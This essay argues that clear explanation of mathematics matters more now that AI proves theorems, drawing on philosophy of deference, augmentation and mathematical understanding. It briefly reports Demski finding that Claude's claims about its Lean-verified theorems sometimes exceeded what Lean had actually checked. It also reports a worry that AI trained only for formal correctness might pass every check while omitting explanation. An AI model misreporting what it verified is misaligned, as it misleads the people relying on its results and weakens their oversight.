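# Augmenting human understanding with AI or deferring to it: the case for explaining mathematics

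## The argument and the mathematics it concerns

Mathematics advances through proofs, which only people wrote for most of its history. Since 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have also proved theorems, including some that everyone who tried had failed to prove. One response is that clear explanation of mathematics now matters more, because it lets people use AI to understand more instead of just deferring to it.

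Nobody has set out this argument in full. Mathematicians, philosophers and people who write about mathematics have each stated parts of it, mostly in 2026, and the numbered version below is a reconstruction from those parts.

### Theorems, proofs and Lean

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning that leads to the statement from axioms or from earlier theorems. Here is a small one. Add up the first few odd numbers and you get a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. No number of examples shows that this always happens, but one line of algebra does. Suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and

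$$n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)^2,$$

so the pattern survives one more step. It holds at the start, since 1 = 1², and therefore it never breaks.

A reader can check that line and still not see why the squares appear. Drawing n² as a block of dots, n rows of n, shows why. Growing the block into the next square takes n dots along one side, n along an adjacent side and one in the corner, which makes 2n + 1, so each odd number is the size of the border that completes the next square. Someone who has seen this can try the same thing with cubes, where the layers that grow each cube into the next have 1, 7, 19 and so on dots, and correctly predict that those numbers add up to cubes (1 + 7 + 19 = 27).

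The picture of the borders is a piece of exposition, which is writing, speech or, in this case, a drawing meant to explain existing mathematics rather than prove something new. Understanding a result means grasping why it holds, and a person who understands it can explain it, adapt it and see where it would fail. A practiced reader could also get the cubes from the algebra, but in a two-hundred-page research proof it is much harder to get from checking the steps to seeing why the result holds.

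Research proofs are also less airtight than the odd-number proof. An author could in principle spell out every step down to the axioms, but Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that papers in some fields run past a hundred pages, referees do not always check them line by line, and experienced readers rely partly on what they call "smell". (Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medal winner, appears throughout this debate.) An argument smells good partly because it seems to explain something, so that a reader can tell which parts are essential and which are routine. Mathematicians have therefore long used understanding as evidence of correctness, and in human work the two mostly occurred together.

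A formal proof is written in a computer language so exact that a program, called a proof assistant, can check every step. In the Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician imagines a letter from a stranger in the Indian city of Erode that purports to contain a proof. She would need hours of study to find out whether the ideas were brilliant or nonsense if the proof were in ordinary prose, but a proof assistant could check the logic for her if it were in the right computer syntax. Lean, the proof assistant that matters most here, has a small trusted component, the kernel, which must accept every proof. Because any program may have bugs, Lean's developers advise users to run a proof through several independent checkers as well, as one developer explains in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

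The public saw what such checking involves in November 2026, when an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported four checks, made within about a day: the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code compiled, the final theorem was exactly that statement, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) That is about as sure as anyone can be of a mathematical fact. But none of the four checks shows why the hypothesis is true, as Torres (2026) pointed out two days later in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

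### How good AI is at mathematics

By December 2026, AI had repeatedly surpassed people at proving theorems. The Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics until the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with the company's model Claude. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports a stronger solution from Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on the same day as the Riemann proof. Before that, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Everyday research has also changed. In October, OpenAI released 377 results at once, most of them from a single prompt.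 As recently as July 2025, it was news that models could solve five of the six problems in a contest for high-school students.

### The premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI outperforms people at producing mathematics.
2. People can respond by deferring to it or by augmenting themselves. To defer is to adopt an answer because the AI gave it, without grasping the reasons. To augment oneself is to use the AI so that one ends up able to understand or do more, including without the AI.
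3. Understanding is worth having even when correct answers are free.
4. AI results do not bring understanding with them.
5. People can learn from a machine that is better than they are.
6. Good explanation moves people from deference towards learning.

Therefore the explanation of mathematics matters more than it did.

The word "more" depends on the first and fourth premises. Understanding had value in 1990, as it does now, and good explanation produced it then too. AI adds a growing stock of correct results that nobody has yet understood. If people could not learn from these results at all, explaining them would be futile, and deference would be the only option.

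Many people report that AI now does mathematics better than humans do. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, writes that autonomous systems do many of the same things as mathematicians, in many cases "both faster and better". Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, his essay from the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, asks readers to suppose that AI can do a reasonable fraction of research tasks and works out what follows for the profession. In August the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that humans and AI could each prove theorems the other could not and that the real strength lay in working together, but the balance has since shifted toward AI.

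The premise is easier to defend if "producing mathematics" means proving things. Mathematicians also choose questions and invent definitions, and some regard that as the harder part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true and easy to prove as soon as he conceived it, because all the difficulty had been in finding the framework needed to state it. The rest of the argument requires only a large supply of proofs that people did not find themselves, so it does not depend on AI also being better at choosing questions and inventing definitions.

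The choice between deferring to AI and using it to augment understanding comes up mostly in discussions of students. At a panel recorded at the same congress, Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that test scores now have two peaks instead of one. Students in one group ask the AI about whatever confuses them, where they once waited five days for office hours, while those in the other paste in their homework and then fail the test. This is a teacher's impression, given without figures, but it does show students using the same tool for opposite purposes. Klowden and Tao describe the hopeful case more generally, writing that AI can "radically augment our natural human abilities".

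The claim that understanding is worth having for its own sake is by far the oldest part of the argument. Nearly everyone credits it to William Thurston, a Fields medalist who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively". Tao quotes the passage, and so does the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad, who places it at the start of Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, and argues that the goals of mathematics go beyond making true statements. On the radio program Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl described a hypothetical oracle that could reveal whether any theorem is true. She said mathematicians would find it unsatisfying, and they already behave accordingly. When a proof settles a question without explaining it, they look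 for another, and people win almost as much praise for reproving old theorems as for proving new ones.

G. H. Hardy, the English number theorist, spoke for an opposing tradition when he called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Bessis thinks the profession has lived by that judgment ever since, whatever its members say in private. He explains that this did little harm because a person usually had to invent new concepts to prove a hard theorem, so at least the author understood the proof, and rewarding proofs indirectly rewarded understanding. AI breaks this link between proving and understanding. Tao says the field may soon face a verified proof of a major theorem "that no human understands well enough to explain".

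The fourth premise, "AI results do not bring understanding with them," should say only that understanding does not come automatically, because sometimes it does come. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, worked with two colleagues and a team from Google DeepMind on a question about the ways of placing a sphere inside certain geometric spaces. They gave a simple case to a system built on Google's Gemini. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Vakil calls the resulting proof elegant and beautifully written, and recalls that it revealed a structure the team had not noticed, which helped them see how the general argument ought to go. They sketched that argument and the AI filled in the details. This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine's mathematics, though these people were already experts in the subject and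 the proof was short enough to follow line by line.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the fullest case for the wider claim that people can keep up, in *Math after AI* on Windows on Theory. He argues that human brains have hardly changed since the Stone Age, yet universities teach quantum mechanics to undergraduates because generations of scientists compressed it into better abstractions. Barak expects AI to compress its own findings in the same way. He is right about the history, but it is less certain that the same will happen with AI, because the earlier compression took a long time and was done by people who needed the result themselves.

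The remaining premise, about explanation itself, is the one most often assumed without being stated. Tao comes nearest to stating it. He wants the profession to give less weight to being first with a proof and more to what he calls digestion, the explaining, refereeing and absorbing that come afterwards. His rule of thumb is that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. But he also warns that a text can be "too slickly written", with routine and hard steps made equally smooth, so that it is easy to read but hard to learn from. If he is right, a pleasant explanation is not necessarily a good one, and the argument requires good ones. How much people learn from any explanation is an empirical question, and none of these authors offers a measurement.

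### What "explanation matters more" can mean

At the end of the congress panel someone in the audience asked whether AI would lead mathematicians to appreciate teaching and exposition more than they have. "I think yes, for sure," said Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist at the Institute for Advanced Study. Vakil agreed, and added that all three panelists would have pushed in that direction before AI. It is the closest anyone has come to stating the conclusion outright. It is also a prediction about the standing of people who explain, which is only one of three things the conclusion might mean:

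- explanation in general gains value, whoever or whatever does it;
- human explainers gain value;
- the skill of reading and questioning explanations gains value.

Explanation in general can become more valuable while the explanations any one person writes become less valuable. Suppose an AI proves a theorem about when a widely used algorithm settles on the right answer, and ten thousand engineers would do better work if they understood it. A lecturer spends a month writing the only good account, and the engineers who read it can now modify the algorithm safely, where before they could only run it. A year later, the AI proves fifty such theorems and writes an account of each in a few minutes, as good as the lecturer's and fitted to what each reader already knows. Losing every explanation would now do far more harm than it would have the year before, but the engineers would hardly notice if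 the lecturer retired.

If a few of the fifty accounts gloss over a condition the algorithm needs, an engineer who asks what happens when the condition does not hold will find the problem. One who accepts the account without question has deferred to an explanation, just as he might have deferred to the theorem alone. Readers who can question an explanation then have a very valuable skill, even if lecturing may still be a less valuable skill than it was.

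The six premises support only the first reading. None of them concerns who does the explaining, and the first, if anything, counts against human explainers, since a machine that is better at proofs may become better at lectures. Steven Strogatz, one of the panel's hosts, thought it obvious that it will, and predicted that AI systems would outdo even Martin Gardner, whose writing on mathematics Vakil had just credited with advancing the subject more than most mathematicians have. The second reading needs the added premise that people explain better than AI does, or that learners need something from a person that a machine cannot give. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, defends a claim of this kind in Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, arguing that learning will continue to depend on human curation. The third reading needs a different premise, that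 AI explanations will sometimes be wrong or too smooth and that readers can learn to notice.

### Critics from two sides

Some mathematicians would rather keep AI out of mathematics than learn to live with it well. The most quoted, Weinreich, called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics" and wanted departments to reserve posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers extra weight in promotion. *News, rumors, gossip*, in the mathematician Michael Harris's newsletter Silicon Reckoner, reports that others at an August 2026 conference would settle for a moratorium. Harris himself objects, in Boston Review, that mathematical research is a "free creative art" and one of the last examples of unalienated labor. Tasmin argues in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* that mathematicians have a moral duty to resist AI companies.

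These objections concern different parts of the argument. Harris's is about doing mathematics, and a better supply of explanations would not restore the pleasure of finding things out. It suggests a third option besides deferring and augmenting, which is to decline to use AI. The moral objection barely challenges the premises, since one could accept all six and still refuse to buy from these companies. Barak replies to Weinreich that anyone who cares about applications cannot ignore what AI discovers, and asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that used AI. That question has been a practical one since November, because number theorists have written many papers that begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and each of them must now decide whether to drop the assumption.

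The opposing view is that deference is nothing to worry about. Spivack, in *The Age of the Navigator*, points out that mathematicians have lived with it for decades. No one followed every line when a computer verified the four-color theorem in 1976, and no one person holds in mind the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Mathematicians trust the checking and study the result at whatever level is useful. Fortnow's remark about chess also supports this view: a person and a program together briefly played better than either alone, but today any human would play worse by departing from the program's advice. Even Barak, who wants people to keep up, expects them to skip steps, much as nobody rechecks a computer's multiplication.

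The precedents are weaker than they look. The classification is too long for one person to understand in full, but people wrote its parts and understood the parts they wrote. A proof that exists only as AI-written code may have no part that anyone has understood. The chess comparison assumes that the aim is to win the game, but Riehl's oracle shows that mathematicians want more than the right answer. The defenders of deference are right, though, about people who need only the fact. An engineer who relies on a theorem that Lean has checked loses nothing by not knowing the proof, and engineers have always used theorems without knowing the proofs. Not knowing the proof is a loss for people who have to extend the theorem, teach it, or notice that it does not apply.

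## Using a better mathematician: augmentation and deference

An engineer who only uses a theorem and a mathematician who has to extend it may both have got it from the same AI. To work out what each has gained or given up, we need more exact definitions of augmentation and deference. Both ideas have a literature much older than theorem-proving AI.

### Augmentation

The term "augmentation" goes back to Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. Computers then mostly ran batches of calculations without anyone interacting with them, and Engelbart wanted them to help people think. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defines augmentation as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it as well as he needs to, and to solve it. An edited version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), counts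 faster and better comprehension as gains in their own right.

That definition doesn't require the person to keep the new capability when the machine is off, so someone who can design a safe bridge only while the software is running still counts as augmented. The argument about mathematics uses "augmentation" in a stricter sense, in which people end up able to understand or do more even without the AI.

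In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) distinguish two uses of computers. In cognitive outsourcing, a person hands over a problem and gets back an answer, such as tomorrow's temperature or the best move in a game of Go. In cognitive transformation, the person absorbs new operations and representations and then thinks with them. Words, maps and algebra were all invented, but people who grow up with them hardly notice that they are using tools.

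Their main example is a program for designing fonts. A neural network learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe a letter with 40 numbers instead of the 4,096 pixels of its image. To find out what boldness is in those terms, the program averages the 40 numbers over a few bold fonts, averages them over a few ordinary ones, and subtracts:

$$b = \bar{z}_{\text{bold}} - \bar{z}_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

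The more of *b* we add to the numbers for any other font, the bolder that font becomes. A beginner would probably embolden a capital A by thickening every stroke, which soon fills in the small triangle at the top. The program lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, so the triangle stays open. Professional designers do the same to keep the letter legible. The network learned this rule from the fonts without anyone programming it, and a user who experiments for long enough can learn it from the program and apply it when drawing by hand.

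Carter and Nielsen did not test that last step on users, though it is the one that matters here. They also concede that the rule is only implicit in the network, and that a better tool would show its principles openly. A designer could use the same software to make a font bold, save it and learn nothing, which would be outsourcing. People can also learn mistakes from such tools. In some similar systems for editing faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training photographs.

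Their example from physics is closer to mathematics. In the 1940s Julian Schwinger and Shin'ichirō Tomonaga described the interaction of light and matter with conventional algebra, while Richard Feynman used diagrams. At a workshop in 1948 the audience acclaimed Schwinger and could not follow Feynman. The two approaches were mathematically equivalent, so neither would have been better if only the answers had mattered. But as physicists got used to the diagrams, they found them more powerful. An AI could similarly help mathematicians by offering a better definition or notation, even for theorems they already have.

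### Deference

Philosophers have defined deference most exactly for opinions that come as probabilities. The simplest rule is to adopt the expert's probability as your own:

$$P(X \mid \text{the expert's probability for } X \text{ is } x) = x.$$

The left-hand side is your probability for X after you learn the expert's. Suppose X is the claim that a certain lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) is true, and the expert is an AI that will give X a probability of either 90% or 10%. If you follow the rule, you adopt whichever probability the AI gives. The rule also constrains your probability before you ask. If you think there is a 75% chance that the AI will give 90%, your probability must already be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

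Philosophers call this rule Reflection. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that it breaks down for modest experts, who are less than certain that their own opinions deserve deference. In one of the paper's examples, adapted here so that the expert is an AI, you think a conjecture is as likely to be true as false. You also know that the AI gives it a probability of 90% if it is true and 20% if it is false, although the AI lacks this information about itself. When the AI gives 90%, you can infer that the conjecture is true and should be certain of it, but Reflection would have you be only 90% confident. Yet this AI is clearly worth listening to, since its probability is on the right side of 50% whether the conjecture is true or false.

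A popular repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this test is too permissive. For example, suppose an AI gives the conjecture a probability of 20% if it is true and 80% if it is false. Once the AI learns which of those two opinions is the expert one, it can infer the truth just as you did, so it passes the test. But anyone who let it choose their side of an even-money bet on the conjecture would lose every time.

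Their own proposal starts from such bets. You defer to an expert, on this view, when you would rather give the expert power of attorney over any decision than make it yourself. They prove that this amounts to a condition they call total trust:

$$E(X \mid \text{the expert's estimate of } X \text{ is at least } t) \ge t$$

for every quantity X and every threshold t. Here E is your own estimate, the average of the values X might have, weighted by how likely you think each one is. When you learn that the expert's estimate is high, yours must be high too, but it need not be the same.

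People rarely trust anyone about everything, and the condition also works for a single question. The blog post *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, a forecaster whom you trust about rain:

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | always |
| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% of the time |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% of the time |
| 0% | 1 day in 5 | never |

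Without a forecast, you would put the chance of rain at 40%. When Alice forecasts a chance of 75% or more, it rains 75% of the time, as total trust requires, but when she forecasts exactly 75%, it rains only 70% of the time, so Reflection fails.

Suppose someone offers you a daily bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it does not. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. On your own, you would always refuse and make nothing. If Alice decides for you, she takes the bet whenever her forecast is 75% or 100%, and you gain $1.20 a day on average. If you hear her forecast and then decide, you take the bet only when her forecast is 100%, and you gain about $1.87 a day. Letting her decide is better than ignoring her, but you do best by combining her forecast with what you know about her.

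Even under total trust, then, the weaker party still has to use some judgment. These conditions also omit the reasons for a belief. Two mathematicians who have worked through the same proof will have matching probabilities too, even if neither defers to the other.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator have agreed to stop acting on their own views about who is right. If they treat the ruling as one more consideration and then do whatever seems best, the arbitration serves no purpose. In the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, the ruling replaces at least some of the reasons they had before. This is justified if they do better, by the standards that already applied to them, when they follow the authority than when they rely on their own assessment.

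Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She argues that when you learn that an authority believes something, that fact should replace your other reasons for and against believing it, rather than being weighed alongside them.

One argument for deferring to AI is based on track records. Suppose an AI answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 70 correctly. You can be right on at most five questions that the AI gets wrong. If you are right on all five, the AI is right on all 30 that you get wrong. So if you go with your own view whenever you disagree, you will be wrong at least six times for every time you are right. To do better than the AI, you would need some way to recognize the questions it gets wrong.

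Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that Zagzebski's rule has odd results when a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. If a student proves a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it, under the rule she should base her belief on the professor's instead of on the proof. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) goes further and concludes that nobody should ever let an authority's belief replace their own reasons.

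The student's case is awkward for Zagzebski because the proof also lets the student understand the theorem. A defender could reply that the student may still use the proof to explain and extend the theorem, while her confidence that it is true depends on the professor. That would be reasonable if she often makes mistakes and the professor seldom does. But then a person can defer about whether a theorem is true and still understand why it is.

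### Why nobody can check everything

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his carburetor needs rebuilding. He thinks such beliefs can be perfectly rational. His reasons for holding them are reasons to think that someone else has good reasons. But these reasons add nothing to the case that smoking causes lung cancer, so a chain of people who trust one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

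Hardwig admits that he could escape his dependence on some experts by studying what they know. "I can and do choose where to establish my intellectual autonomy," he writes. If he tried to do this in every field, he would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He also can't test the experts by arguing with them, because only people with the relevant training can tell whether an objection that seems good to him really is.

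Experts are in the same position within their own fields. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of pictures and found 47 of the events they were looking for. No author could have done this alone, and many did not know how the team had arrived at a given number. Hardwig leaves readers to decide whether a person can know something without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or whether the group knows it and no single member does. Neither description fits an AI proof that nobody has followed in any part, because trust then ends with a file and the programs that checked it.

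### Four hard cases

A calculator looks like a clear case of outsourcing. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* contrasts tools that people can internalize, such as the abacus and Arabic numerals, with tools that compete with human thinking. Skilled abacus users can calculate by picturing the beads, but using a calculator to divide doesn't make anyone better at long division.

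Yet a student might use that key to explore the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, where each number is the sum of the two before it. She divides each by the one before and gets 2, 1.5, 1.667, 1.6, 1.625, 1.615. The ratios seem to be settling down. Each ratio is 1 plus the reciprocal of the previous ratio, so if they settle at some number x, then x must equal 1 + 1/x. The positive solution is about 1.618. She trusted the calculator for every division, but she can write this explanation on a blackboard without it.

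Mathematicians have long deferred to others about theorems. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) points out that they often have to form a belief about a result without access to a proof. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* discusses how they also build on theorems without checking the details of the proofs. The practice has risks. Greiffenhagen recounts a 1935 survey that found 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. According to a summary in the Diversity Reading List, Andersen and colleagues argue that mathematicians protect their own work and other people's by waiting until several experts have checked a proof before relying on it without reading it. A mathematician who does this defers to the experts about whether the theorem is true, but she still has to know its exact statement herself to tell whether her own case meets the conditions.

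The same is true of a lemma that an AI has proved in Lean. Nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is correct, but Lean checks only that it proves the formal statement, which may differ from the one people had in mind. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If zero counts as a natural number, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and an AI could produce a valid formal proof that the theorem is false. Someone therefore has to read the statement, but this takes much less knowledge of the formal language than writing the proof, as Andrew Sutherland notes in a section he contributed to Etingof's *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026).

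Tao has compared using AI to taking a helicopter to a destination and missing the journey. Building on this comparison, the blog post *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* argues that expertise will become more valuable, because answers are fragile when nobody can survey the steps that led to them, and skilled people will have to check them. Lean weakens this argument considerably for proofs, since a program can check steps that no person would have time for, but the argument still applies to choosing what to prove.

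The last case is a student who asks an AI why √2 is not a fraction and gets the standard proof. If √2 were a fraction p/q in lowest terms, then p² = 2q², so p would be even. Writing p as 2r gives q² = 2r², so q would be even as well, and the fraction would not be in lowest terms. The student checks every line and can reproduce the proof in an exam. But she can't adapt it to √3, although she would only have to replace "even" with "divisible by 3". She also can't find where the argument fails for √4, which is a whole number. It fails at the first step, because p² can be divisible by 4 when p is only divisible by 2. She has not deferred about √2, because she followed the proof and would go on believing the result if the AI took it back, but she has not gained much from the proof either.

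Deference concerns what a belief rests on, while augmentation concerns what a person can do afterwards. An hour with an AI can therefore involve both, as it did for the student with the calculator, or very little of either, as it did for the student with √2. Both come in degrees and depend on the task. So the argument's second premise, that people can respond to AI by deferring or by augmenting themselves, is too simple if it means they must pick one. Everyone defers about most things, but people can choose where they do it.

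### Choosing where to defer

Pavel Etingof, a mathematician at MIT, wants students to defer to AI on almost nothing in their papers. His main rule is "You should keep abreast of the math in anything you discuss with AI." He says students who use an AI's proof should understand every detail, write their own version and be able to explain all of it on the spot.

Etingof gives two reasons. The first is that an AI can produce a convincing argument that depends on a hidden absurd assumption, such as that all odd numbers are prime, and whoever publishes it is responsible for it. The second, more important reason is that students are there to learn mathematics and enjoy it, which they cannot do if AI does the work for them. He compares using AI for homework exercises to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. The first reason has lost some of its force since he wrote the guide in May, because models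 have improved and increasingly produce proofs that a program has checked, but the second would hold even if AI never made a mistake.

Students can follow the rule and still use AI a lot. Etingof points out that researchers often skip calculations that might be illuminating because they would take too long, and that AI makes many of them worth doing. He suggests trying a problem before asking about it, and asking for hints before asking for a solution. He even recommends a little deference to save time, by giving an AI's proof to a second model, telling it that you are skeptical, and reading the proof only once the models agree that it is right. He warns that their agreement is weak evidence, since models can share blind spots.

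The rule is stricter than the one mathematicians follow with each other's theorems, which they cite without reading the proofs. This is partly because a published theorem has an author who is responsible for it. An AI cannot be responsible for anything, so whoever uses its proof has to be. This works well for a student's first paper, but it cannot work for the Riemann proof, because nobody could follow all 17 million lines in full detail.

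Klowden and Tao are more concerned with the tools themselves. They argue that AI should remain centered on people by meeting human needs, expanding what people can think and benefiting most of humanity instead of a few. For the medium term, they borrow a distinction from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team probes it for weaknesses. In mathematics, the blue team creates new work and the red team checks it. AI is fairly safe on the red team, but it is unsafe on the blue team whenever it produces more than the people or proof assistants on the red team can verify.

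When Klowden and Tao wrote this in March, AI could not yet settle deep conjectures on its own. It now can, and proof assistants can check the results, so their rule would allow AI to create a great deal of mathematics. Their worry about "odorless" proofs has held up better. People who write up a proof usually also convey why it works, what motivated it and whether it might extend to other problems. They suggest that an AI trained only for formal correctness could leave all of this out and still pass every test.

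Klowden and Tao also consider a future in which AI matches or exceeds experts at everything. People could then treat thinking as a chore and hand it over completely, but Klowden and Tao fear this could leave them unable to monitor or even understand the systems in charge. They would rather see human and artificial intelligence as two planets, neither at the center of the universe. People can accept that the other planet exists and still care most about their own. Klowden and Tao are arguing for what people should want from AI, and they do not show that tools built in this spirit make their users more capable.

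In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski (2026) reports what happened when he used AI for mathematics that was supposed to describe the real world. Abram Demski works on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He and Anson Berns wanted to know when people can justifiably trust an AI. They planned to carry over the theorems of Dorst and colleagues to logical inductors, which are idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. A logical inductor can represent either human science as it progresses or an AI as it gets better. They did most of the work with Claude, which Demski asked to verify everything in Lean.

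He had read neither the Lean proofs nor the formal statements of the theorems. Instead, he questioned the AI about whether the formal versions matched its claims, and studied the ordinary-language proofs as he would any paper. Several times this exposed a big gap between what the AI had claimed and what Lean had verified, and he assumes there are more.

Even with those gaps closed, the explanations would have to match the ideas Demski was trying to express, and those ideas would have to match reality. Lean cannot check either. Adding an assumption can easily make a theorem about trust provable, and Lean will accept the proof whether or not any actual person or AI satisfies that assumption. A reader can compare a formal statement of Fermat's last theorem with the usual one because mathematicians agree on what the theorem means, but trust has no agreed definition. An impressive mathematical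 model used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard about the subject, but as Demski points out, people can now produce one without thinking hard.

He calls the resulting backlog "intellectual debt". He isn't confident that the work went faster than it would have without AI, but he could keep making progress in a way that was new to him. When he wrote the post, he had spent a couple of weeks going back over the results to understand them, and he expected to need at least a couple more to write a rough draft in his own words. He also had a list of problems with the whole approach. One is that it ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, predictions that come true because people believe them. These could easily occur with an AI that people trust, and no proof checker would have detected the omission.

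## What it is to understand a proof, and why it matters

Lean had accepted Demski's theorems, but he still needed weeks to understand them. A domino puzzle shows the same gap on a smaller scale. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares. This is impossible, and a computer can prove it by brute force. The program puts a domino on the first empty square, then on the next, backs up whenever it gets stuck, and stops when it has tried every possibility.

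A shorter proof uses the colors of the squares. Neighboring squares have different colors, so a domino always covers one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same color, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. But 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, so they can't cover this board.

The search settles only this board, while the coloring argument also settles a ten-by-ten board without opposite corners and any other board with unequal numbers of black and white squares. The coloring also helps with boards it doesn't rule out. If you remove one black square and one white square from anywhere on the original board, it shows that dominoes can cover the rest. A closed loop can pass through every square of the original board once, always stepping to a neighbor. Colors alternate along the loop, so each stretch between the two gaps has an even number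 of squares and can be filled with dominoes laid end to end.

Having equal numbers of each color does not guarantee that dominoes can cover the board, though. If you remove both neighbors of a corner square and two squares of the corner's color elsewhere, 30 squares of each color remain, but no domino can cover the corner.

Someone who understands the idea can also adapt it, for example to show that 21 straight strips of three squares cannot cover a chessboard with one corner missing. Two colors no longer help, because each strip covers two squares of one color and one of the other. Three colors work if each diagonal row gets the next color in rotation, starting from the missing corner. Every strip then covers one square of each color, so 21 strips would cover 21 squares of each, but the board has 20, 22 and 21.

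### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad argues that understanding mathematics consists of having certain abilities. If a teacher says that a student understands complex analysis and you ask what she means, she will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems he can apply. Understanding the concept of a group includes being able to define it, recognize examples and use theorems about it. The list of abilities is open-ended, and it is longer for an expert than for a student. Avigad accepts this because people's ordinary talk of understanding is just as open-ended.

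Checking a proof is only one of the abilities. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who asked in 1908 whether understanding a proof meant examining each step and finding it correct. Poincaré thought almost everyone wants more, including to know why the steps are "linked together in one order rather than in another". The philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris have developed this idea, arguing that understanding a proof requires seeing it as a rational plan and being able to reconstruct how someone would arrive at it. The domino search has a plan too, but "try everything" would be the plan for any puzzle of this kind, so you learn nothing about chessboards from knowing it.

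One of Avigad's examples concerns sums of two squares. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are such sums, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens, because

$$(a^2 + b^2)(c^2 + d^2) = (ac - bd)^2 + (ad + bc)^2.$$

Anyone who remembers high-school algebra can multiply out both sides and confirm that they match, but this doesn't explain where the right-hand side came from. The second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b², which mathematicians call the norm of a + bi. The norm of a product is the product of the norms. Since 5 is the norm of 2 + i and 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i, their product, 65, is the norm of (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, which is 4² + 7².

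Now you can see why 65 is also 8² + 1². Replacing 3 + 2i with 3 − 2i changes the product to 8 − i. You can also guess a new theorem. If you replace i with √−2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of that form should also have that form, and it does. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 5² + 2·2².

The first proof is shorter and requires less background, so the easier proof to read can be the less illuminating one.

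Philosophers have more often asked what makes a proof explanatory than what makes a reader understand it. The first question goes back at least to Aristotle, who required demonstrations to start from things "prior to and explanatory of the conclusion" (quoted in *Proofs*, 2023). In an influential 1978 answer, Mark Steiner argued that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem. If you vary that property and keep the idea of the proof, you should see the theorem change in response. The coloring argument passes this test when strips replace dominoes, and the norm argument passes when √−2 replaces i, but the domino search fails.

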